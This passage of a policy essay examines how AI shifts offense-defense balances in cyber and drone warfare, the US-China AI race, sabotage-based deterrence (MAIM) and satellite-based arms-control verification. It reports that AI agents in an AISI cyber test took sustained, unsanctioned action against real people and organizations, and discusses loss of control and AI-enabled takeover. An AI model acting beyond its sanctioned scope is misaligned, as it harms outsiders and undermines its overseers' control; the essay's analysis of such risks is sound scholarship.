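The low cost matters as much as the success rate. At $168 a run, one attempt on each of a thousand such networks would cost $168,000, about what one skilled specialist might earn in a year. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that most known cyber operations have lacked strategic importance largely because too few experts were available to carry them out, and that AI will ease this shortage. If he is right, states will have more to fear from intrusions than they did when Buchanan wrote.

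Companies can restrict access to their best models, but this only delays the spread of similar hacking abilities. AISI found in July that leading open models, which anyone can download and modify, were about as good at hacking as the best restricted models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

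Even defensive testing can cause real intrusions. AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. If agents did this to a government agency in a rival country, officials there might suspect that someone had ordered it.

### Found, fixed and exploited

Software makers and researchers are finding flaws at a record rate. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news article. Another public count for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI. Only 442 of the 2026 discoveries came from Anthropic, although its Project Glasswing has been the best-known effort to find flaws with AI.

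Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. By the middle of the year Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing, of which 126 had become published entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. In November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, plus 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. Some of the others may be harmless, but someone still has to check each one.

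Attackers have used few of the flaws that AI has found. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for other flaws. It recorded nearly 500 newly exploited flaws of all kinds in those six months, compared with 884 in all of 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 13 percent higher than the 2025 total, while the number of known flaws more than doubles. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, AI is more likely to help defenders.

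This is encouraging, but these counts include a flaw only after somebody notices an attack that uses it, and attackers don't publish the flaws they find. Google's researchers, however, counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Most of the growth seemed to come from flaws that were already public, possibly because attackers were using AI to study the fixes.

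How quickly organizations install fixes is therefore crucial. The security company Synack found that its customers took an average of 38 days to install them in 2025, down from 63 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). But Google described a case in which an AI system found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups joined them within a week.

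Suppose organizations take 38 days on average to install a security fix, and each one still exposed has the same chance of installing it every day. After four days, 90 percent would still be exposed, compared with 14 percent if the average were two days. Large networks are harder to protect because an attacker may need only one vulnerable machine, just as a single surviving launcher can spoil a first strike.

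Haigh advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. Many wait because an update can break something else, and some old equipment can't take updates at all. The NCSC advises replacing such equipment if its owner can't bring it back within support, Computer Weekly reported, but that is expensive for a water company whose pumps still work.

### Cheap code and proofs

In the long run, defenders have an important advantage because the maker of a program can search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. According to ScienceBlog's description of the RAND report on future warfare by Burdette and colleagues, attackers currently need only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders must protect everything. If AI removes most flaws before release, attackers will have far fewer to find. AI also makes it cheaper to rewrite old programs, which few companies wanted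 to pay for.

A machine-checked proof can go further than a search. It shows mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, and a computer verifies each step. In 2009 Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, after about 20 person-years of work on about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, proving a program with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, so few others have tried. AI that writes proofs is removing much of that work.

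However, a proof covers only what people thought to specify. It won't stop an employee from giving away a password or an administrator from misconfiguring a router. AISI's specialists made such a router mistake on a network they had designed to be secure, which gave the Astra models their head start. ScienceBlog also mentions that an AI system guarding a network is itself a target, and an attacker who takes it over may gain control of everything it protects.

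For software that someone maintains, the attacker's advantage is probably temporary, like the early stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a growing search for flaws. How long it lasts will depend more on how fast people install fixes than on how fast AI finds flaws. It could last as long as the equipment does in power stations and water systems that keep the same equipment for decades, and these are among the targets a state would most want to attack in a war.

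A rival cannot see whether a state is searching code to repair it or to break in, but it can see some of the repairs. Many American and Chinese offices use the same software. When the United States reports a flaw to the maker, the fix protects Chinese users too, and American hackers lose a way in. Disclosure is therefore a costly signal of the kind Kydd described, but an incomplete one, because outsiders cannot see how many flaws a state keeps for itself.

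### Drones at the front

Both armies in Ukraine rely on small drones that cost several hundred dollars each. A pilot steers each drone into a target using video from its camera, and by 2025 many of these drones could fly about 20 kilometers. Other drones watch the front almost continuously, so a column of tanks has little chance of arriving unseen. In early 2025 a senior Ukrainian lawmaker estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides.

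These drones have mostly helped whichever side is defending. Attackers have to move in the open, where they are visible, while defenders can stay in cellars and dugouts. Russia was on the offensive throughout 2025 and took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory. A drone with a range of 20 kilometers also cannot threaten a capital far behind the front.

A drone's short range doesn't protect people who live within it, though. Russian drone pilots have hunted civilians in the city of Kherson from across the Dnipro river. Attacking troops can also use short-range drones against the trucks that supply a defender.

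Constant surveillance of the front doesn't reveal everything. *The Illusion of Transparency* disputes the common claim that drones have made the battlefield transparent. It also points out that in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, Turkey gave Azerbaijan training and intelligence as well as drones. In August 2024, two and a half years into a war with heavy drone use, Ukraine assembled several brigades and invaded Russia's Kursk region by surprise.

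AI has started to remove one of the cheapest defenses against drones, radio jamming. In the 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre said that most drones in Ukraine were remotely piloted and depended completely on the link to their operators. Both sides have since used drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which nobody can jam, and drones whose software locks onto a target and finishes the attack after losing the link. These drones help a defender stop tanks, but they also help an attacker reach the defender's trenches and supply roads.

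### Drones far behind the front

The situation is different behind the front, where a defender can stop most drones and still be hit in many places. Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in July 2025, compared with a few hundred in July 2024. On the night of September 6–7, 2025, it sent 810 drones and decoys and 13 missiles. Ukraine's air force said it stopped 747 of the drones, or 92 percent, but only four of the missiles, and that 54 drones and nine missiles hit 33 places.

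Finding the drones has been cheap. Ukraine put microphones on poles across the country to pick up the sound of drone engines. By 2024 it had nearly 10,000 microphones, which cost about $500 each, or around $5 million in total. By comparison, one modern missile for the American Patriot air defense system costs about $4 million.

Shooting the drones down is more expensive, but the price varies widely with the method. Russia pays an estimated $20,000 to $50,000 for its standard long-range drone. If one costs $35,000 and the defender uses a $4 million Patriot missile to stop it, the offense-defense ratio *r* is about 0.009. The manufacturer makes only about 600 of these missiles a year, fewer than the drones Russia sent on that one September night. Ukraine therefore saves them for shooting down missiles and uses machine guns, jamming and small interceptor drones against the drones. If an interceptor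 drone costs $3,000 and one in three hits, stopping a drone costs $9,000, and *r* rises to about 3.9.

This calculation leaves out geography. Suppose an attacker has 100 drones, worth $3.5 million, and can send them at any of 100 sites. The defender needs 300 interceptors at every site, or 30,000 in total, which cost $90 million. For a single attack, *r* is 0.04. But each attack uses up only 300 interceptors, which cost $0.9 million to replace, so after about 35 attacks the attacker has spent more in total than the defender. Cheap interceptors may therefore do much better in a long war than against a surprise attack. Earlier warning also helps, because one group of interceptors can then cover several sites.

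Neither side's advantage has lasted. Russia has added decoys, which waste interceptors, and jet-powered drones, which are too fast for many interceptors to catch. Better interceptors will probably follow, and then better drones. The defender of a large country will still have to protect more places than the attacker has to strike.

Ukraine has used the same advantage against Russia. In October 2025 its drones reached an oil refinery in Tyumen, about 2,000 kilometers away. In the June 2025 raid on Russia's bombers, it used 117 small, short-range drones, but one of the airfields they hit is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20.

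### Numbers against quality

The RAND report also examines whether large numbers of cheap weapons can beat fewer, better ones. It uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War, in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. For example, suppose 300 advanced robotic fighters, each able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, face 950 simpler ones. The advanced force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the simpler force has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the simpler force wins with about 300 aircraft left.

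According to ScienceBlog, a large force of cheaper aircraft used to cost more in total than a small force of better ones. AI could change this because an autonomous aircraft needs no trained pilot, ejection seat or life support. The report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter like the experimental American Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost about a third less than 300 crewed ones.

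In the model, the advantage goes to whichever side can concentrate its forces, which could be the attacker or the defender. Suppose two states have 1,000 identical drones each, and the defender spreads its drones evenly over four regions. If the attacker sends all 1,000 against one region, it destroys the 250 drones there and loses only about 32. If the defender sees them coming and can bring in its other drones in time, the sides are equal. Real swarms may not work this way, since the model assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy.

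*The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that cheap AI-guided weapons are particularly dangerous for the United States, which has invested heavily in aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and missile defenses. The same trend helps small countries that fear invasion. But the defender's advantage at the front may not last, because it exists largely because attackers have to expose soldiers and expensive vehicles. An army that could send thousands of cheap ground robots across the front, and accept losing most of them, would be much harder to deter.

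### What a neighbor would see

Some drones are fairly easy to recognize as defensive. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and European leaders then discussed a "drone wall" of sensors and interceptors along the EU's eastern border. A small interceptor drone that can only hit other drones cannot bomb a city. Russian planners could still object that such interceptors would protect an advancing army, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did in 1973, but a border defense could do this only if its sensors and interceptors moved with the army.

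Attack drones are much harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Range used to be the best clue, but the raid on the Russian bombers made it less reliable. Any state with a large stock of short-range drones could in principle hide some in trucks near a rival's airfields, and the rival would have to guard against it. A neighbor can still learn something from tests and from where an army stores its drones. It can't conclude much from low peacetime stocks of long-range drones, because a factory that makes one kind can often switch to another.

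Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military competition in AI because they show what works and spread the skills to use it. They point out that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share such knowledge. They argue that whether this makes a war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new technology favors attack or defense. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that a state would threaten its rivals least if it bought interceptors and short-range drones and kept both near its own border.

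## Does the race to build advanced AI create a security dilemma of its own?

A country can reassure a neighbor by keeping its interceptor drones near the border, but it can't offer similar reassurance about a data center. The same computers, running the same AI model, can switch within hours from answering customers' questions to searching a rival's networks for flaws, and satellite images would not show the change.

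Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give a similar example in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, in a passage they say Claude largely wrote. One model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". Jervis's test for tanks, whether a state would still need them if its rival had none, doesn't help much either. Companies would build and sell AI regardless of what other countries did, so a rival can't tell from the build-up alone whether to worry.

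Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when others can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't integrated into the economy. AI in general fails both conditions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on their work to suggest that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be an exception, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centers and nobody would depend on its product yet.

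The candidates for such a project are ordinary businesses, which is a problem because the same work that might alarm Beijing also produces their next commercial models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks.

*Demonstrating Restraint* also describes how a foreign government might fear that the first country to own such AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every field indefinitely, perhaps even against a nuclear power. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but the prospect may be enough to make a rival act, as with systems for tracking missile launchers.

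### Is it an arms race?

An arms race is a military build-up in which rivals react to each other. Much of the spending on AI is not military and would happen without a rival. In Richardson's terms, this spending reflects *g*, a country's own ambitions, more than *k*, its reaction to another country's arms. Some military AI is also ordinary modernization. An army that buys software to schedule truck repairs would probably want it even if no other army had any.

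*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses, but that it could include an arms race in military AI. Some prefer the term "technology race". In one model that combines an arms race with a patent race, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety research can raise the risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

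Others think using AI well matters more than inventing it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to a marathon as well as a sprint. In the marathon, countries build up the benefits of AI, minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If this is right, a country a few months behind in research has little reason to panic, and being careful about safety helps it win.

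The adoption view fits a world in which AI improves gradually and spreads quickly, but it fits much less well if one country could turn a short lead into a permanent one. Some American leaders talk as if that were possible. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

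Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, doubt that China is in the same race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people associated with the United States. Technology companies have an interest in telling this story because it helps them argue against regulation. Washington has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government in an all-out race.

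This is reasonable evidence that China had not made superintelligence a public priority. It is weaker evidence about secret programs, because a government that was racing would have good reason not to say so. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already is. That would be a spiral in the strict sense, in which the mistaken belief that China was racing led it to race.

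### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should not want a race.

A lead in advanced AI would be decisive only if it came too quickly for rivals to catch up and could defeat nuclear retaliation. A rival that believed this would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished. If China didn't understand the stakes, it would have no such reason to attack, but it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but secrecy is unlikely to work at that scale. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the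 race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Spying makes the United States' position worse. Racing gains the United States little if China can steal its AI work, but if China can't steal it, China has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions raise the danger of losing control of the AI. A system that could overpower any army would be catastrophic if it acted against its owner's wishes, and an advance fast enough to leave every rival behind would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a small group in a company or government the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

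Rendall and colleagues assume less and reach a similar conclusion. They name three dangers: the other side wins, the race causes a war, or humans lose control of AI altogether. They give the most weight to losing control. A race takes time and money away from safety research, makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it, and may let the least cautious developer decide the outcome for everyone.

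They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman about the danger of war. They note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful. They think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. This exposes a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument, because the first danger they describe depends on leaders holding beliefs that many may not hold. Their argument also applies only to a race for dominance, and they say the United States can try to keep a general lead in technology without one.

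If racing is this dangerous, the AI race is Jervis's stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give example payoffs of 10 each if both countries hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a country that races alone while the other gets 0. By the same calculation as in the earlier stag hunt, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above 1/9. It could therefore hold back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat, and inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

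But this low threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If the country that held back alone got a payoff of −20 instead of 0, it would need to be 72 percent sure that its rival would hold back too.

### Is falling behind worse?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts and companies would enforce a treaty to slow AI development, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They compare this to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone else down would help it. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise.

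The history Dodge and Hochberg recount shows that unenforced agreements fail, which is an argument for either strong verification or no agreement at all. Their claim that verification is impossible is harder to reconcile with their own plan. If American allies control advanced chips tightly enough to keep them from China, it should be possible to count a good share of those chips, and proposals to monitor computing power start from that idea. They admit that existing controls leak badly. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

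A calculation by Katzke and Futerman shows how a government could decide to race without being reckless. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, building is safer. But if racing also brings a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk rises to about 23 percent, and holding back is slightly safer.

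*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the fear that restrains nuclear powers may not restrain AI developers. A nuclear first strike is worth launching only if the prize is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *π* is 0.5, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. The worse the retaliation, the greater the restraint.

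Now let *π* be the chance that the developer keeps control of its AI and *D* the damage to everyone if it doesn't. A country that holds back may still suffer *D* if its rival builds the AI and loses control of it. If the rival is certain to build it and has the same chance of losing control, the expected damage is the same whether or not the country races, so *D* doesn't affect the choice. Racing is then worthwhile for any prize above 20, however large *D* is. If there is only an even chance that the rival would build it, the prize must be worth more than 520. A larger *D* therefore discourages a government from racing only to the extent that it thinks holding back would make the catastrophe less likely.

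Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead in AI could use part of that lead to work on safety. This would help if the country actually did so. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan also depends on China not attacking first and on the leading government caring about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

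### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, and expecting this would discourage states from trying. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists forms the sabotage could take, including cyberattacks on data centers and physical strikes on the computers and energy supplies that training requires.

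This is mainly deterrence by denial, since it threatens to make the project fail. But unlike minefields or interceptors, it works only by attacking another country. To be ready, a state would have to break into its rival's networks well in advance, which would give the rival the same reasons Buchanan described for fearing the worst.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics who call the threat of sabotage coercive mistake self-defense for aggression, because the coercive act is the attempt to gain total power. That may be true of a deliberate bid for dominance. But an American company building a better product could just as sincerely call the saboteur the aggressor, and each side would be sure that its own purpose was obvious.

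MAIM also makes protecting an AI project look threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The ABM Treaty rested on similar reasoning, since it left cities exposed so that neither side could attack safely. But companies need strong security against criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep model weights, the files that contain a trained model, away from terrorists. A state could protect the weights without alarming its rival by guarding the files closely and leaving the buildings exposed, but the rival would then have to rely more on missiles than on hackers to sabotage the project.

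### What the threat requires

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the state making it can see the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers might spread training across many sites or hide it underground, and that a rival could see a data center without knowing what its AI can do.

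Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily, and that most companies' security is lax. They suggest that states could get better information by demanding inspections under threat of sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt advanced AI development, calls this circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat meant to obtain them.

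The state must also judge when a project becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Critics object that companies will hand this research over to AI gradually, so no single step will seem to justify an attack. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict their own models' abilities, and that foreign spies would find this even harder. It also warns that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to respond.

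Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also think an exact line is unnecessary, because vague threats can deter too. For example, nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

Vagueness makes mistakes more likely, though. Suppose one project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and a spy agency flags 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a state that sabotaged every flagged project would usually be attacking ordinary research.

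It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. MIRI notes that developers save their progress during training and can restart from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the ones it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. If each attack sets a project back three months, the attacker must succeed every three months to keep the project from getting closer to completion.

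Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might not stop a determined state. They argue that the threat would still make it spend money on protection and choose less risky methods, and that a state which ignored every warning would reveal its intentions. But the United States might protect its data centers heavily because it feared sabotage, not because it wanted to rule the world, and its rival would see the same protection either way.

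Limiting escalation may be hardest of all. MAIM relies on a ladder of steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks to missiles, so that the target can back down early. MIRI thinks the lower steps are probably too weak to deter a government that expects to win everything, which would push the attacker toward punishing its rival in other ways. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. The blogger thezvi notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea got nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

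Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even without MAIM, so agreed lines and warnings can only help. This is their best argument, and it supports talks about what each side would find intolerable, but it is a weaker argument for deliberately keeping data centers vulnerable. They compare sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

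Some alternatives would make AI projects harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want a more resilient AI industry, drawing on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. The case for resilience resembles Schelling's argument that a state able to survive an attack has less reason to hurry. The comparison fails if the first superintelligence would be decisive, because a resilient project is then what the other side fears. Drexler would instead change what states compete to build, using AI for defenses that protect everyone.

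### Calls to slow down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Tools for slowing down together matter because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios. Trump played down the call and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote this as an example of the race narrative.

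Amodei gave details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires outside tests and lets the government block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies write rules that suit them.

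Chinese institutions have also expressed more concern. In November the government's economic planners promised faster AI legislation and new safety standards. The Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that some in the Party take the danger of losing control of AI seriously, though neither it nor the planners' promise is an offer to slow down.

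The two countries could still disagree about whom a slowdown favors. AISI found that open models trail restricted ones in hacking by four to seven months. If Chinese models trail American ones by the same amount, a wait of 60 to 90 days observed only by American companies would use up from a little over a quarter to about three-quarters of their lead. If both countries waited, the gap would remain, and Chinese leaders might see the agreement as a way to keep them second. Hatz describes a similar reaction to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

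## Can AI monitoring reassure rivals without helping them attack?

Governments are reluctant to accept limits on AI, or on anything else that matters to their safety, unless they can check that their rivals are keeping to them. Verification eases a security dilemma because a state that wrongly trusts its rival finds out sooner. In the numerical stag hunt, A had to be two-thirds sure that B would hold back, because A got 0 if B armed alone. Suppose that inspections give A an 80 percent chance of noticing B's build-up in time to arm as well, which would give A a payoff of 2. A then gets 1.6 on average when B arms, so it needs to be only 29 percent sure that B will hold back before doing the same. B also has less reason to cheat, since it would rarely get a head start.

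### What the inspectors did

Until it expired, New START gave the United States and Russia several overlapping sources of information about each other's nuclear forces. Twice a year they exchanged figures on their missiles, bombers and warheads, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between exchanges, they notified each other when a weapon's location or status changed. For example, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the Votkinsk factory, which helped American satellites follow it. The two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites.

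Inspectors then checked samples of this information. Each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only undeployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, in which case the inspectors counted the bumps in the cover.

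Counting the warheads on one missile at a time can still deter cheating. Suppose a state secretly adds a warhead to 50 of its 500 missiles. An inspector who picks a missile at random has a 10 percent chance of choosing one of the 50, and ten inspections a year have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If the state cheats on only five missiles, the yearly chance falls to about 10 percent, but five extra warheads would make little difference.

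Both governments used the system heavily. The Arms Control Association reports that they had carried out 252 inspections by February 2018, the maximum for seven years. By April 2022 they had exchanged 23,609 notifications, or nearly six a day, according to its *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, and over the next few months the United States did the same.

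The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But the department thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. The missing inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it, the department said. The promise not to interfere with satellites and the yearly public reports on Russian compliance also ended when the treaty expired.

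### Inspectors in orbit

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report from Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, proposes replacing inspectors' visits with satellites and agreed displays. At a time the other side chose, a state would open a silo door or uncover the warheads on a missile while a satellite passed overhead. It would also paint codes on its bombers that satellites could read. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified, is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to it until 1986, checking compliance mainly with satellites and other intelligence.

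AI would process the large volume of images. Radar satellites can see at night and through clouds, so software could use their images to count the bombers at an air base and sort them by type. When the sky cleared, the software would direct sharper cameras to read the codes.

Software can also compare two radar images of the same ground and pick out small changes, such as fresh tire tracks near a warhead store. Hosts could make the tracks easier to see by covering the access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses similar comparisons to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites.

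In one commercial satellite photograph of a submarine with open hatches, the bumps in the tubes could be missiles or protective seals. The best American spy satellites take images about three times as sharp, but no camera in orbit can tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy of the same shape, so a display can establish only the maximum number of warheads a missile might carry. Morić and Korda accept that their system would at first be less likely than on-site inspection to catch cheating, though they expect the gap to shrink with experience. It would work best for monitoring missiles and bombers, which are hard to hide. It would be worse at detecting small changes in warhead numbers, which is what the United States was unsure about with Russia in 2024.

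### How often would the software be wrong?

Morić and Korda show software sorting aircraft at Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, but give no error rate in their text. Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri did report accuracy for a 2017 test, in which software searched about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. The software suggested about 2,100 places, and people checked them in about 42 minutes, roughly 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye. The results were about as accurate as an unaided search, scoring around 90 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed sites and false alarms.

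Most of the 2,100 places cannot have been missile sites, so the software saved a great deal of time, but people still had to reject its mistakes. Today's software is much better, but a treaty monitor looks for something far rarer than missile sites, which makes false alarms a bigger problem.

Suppose software checks 500 sites every week, which makes 26,000 checks a year, and only two of those checks involve a real violation. The software flags 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent activity. The table shows what happens if monitors act on one sensor's alarm, or wait until two or three sensors with the same error rates agree.

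| | False alarms per year | Violations caught per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 260 | 1.9 | 0.7% |
| Two sensors agree | 2.6 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Three sensors agree | 0.03 | 1.7 | 99% |

As with interceptors, these figures hold only if the failures are independent. A crane repairing a silo door looks much like a crane loading a missile in both radar and camera images, so all three sensors might flag the repair.

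The host can help by announcing such work in advance. If it announces 90 percent of the innocent activity that would set off the first sensor, the 260 false alarms fall to 26. The notifications under New START were therefore valuable even though a cheater could have falsified them. Morić and Korda point out that inspections rarely uncover a direct violation, and that a refusal to explain something odd is better evidence of a violation.

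### Proof of compliance can be a target list

Rivals might reject effective monitoring because it could reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that an agreement must let each state see enough to catch cheating while keeping enough hidden that the agreement doesn't weaken it in a war. If catching cheating requires more access than a state can safely allow, there is no agreement, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

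*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) develops the argument that monitoring an agreement can also help a rival spy. A state that wants to prove it has no banned weapons at its bases must reveal where the bases are, which gives its rival a list of targets. Inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and each side quietly accepted this.

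Russia made this complaint when it suspended New START in February 2023, two months after Ukrainian drones struck Engels, one of its main bomber bases. Putin said that Western countries wanted Russia's strategic defeat and yet "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". He had other reasons to put pressure on Washington, and the treaty had worked for years with inspectors at the same bases. But a government would understandably not welcome inspectors from a country that was arming its enemy.

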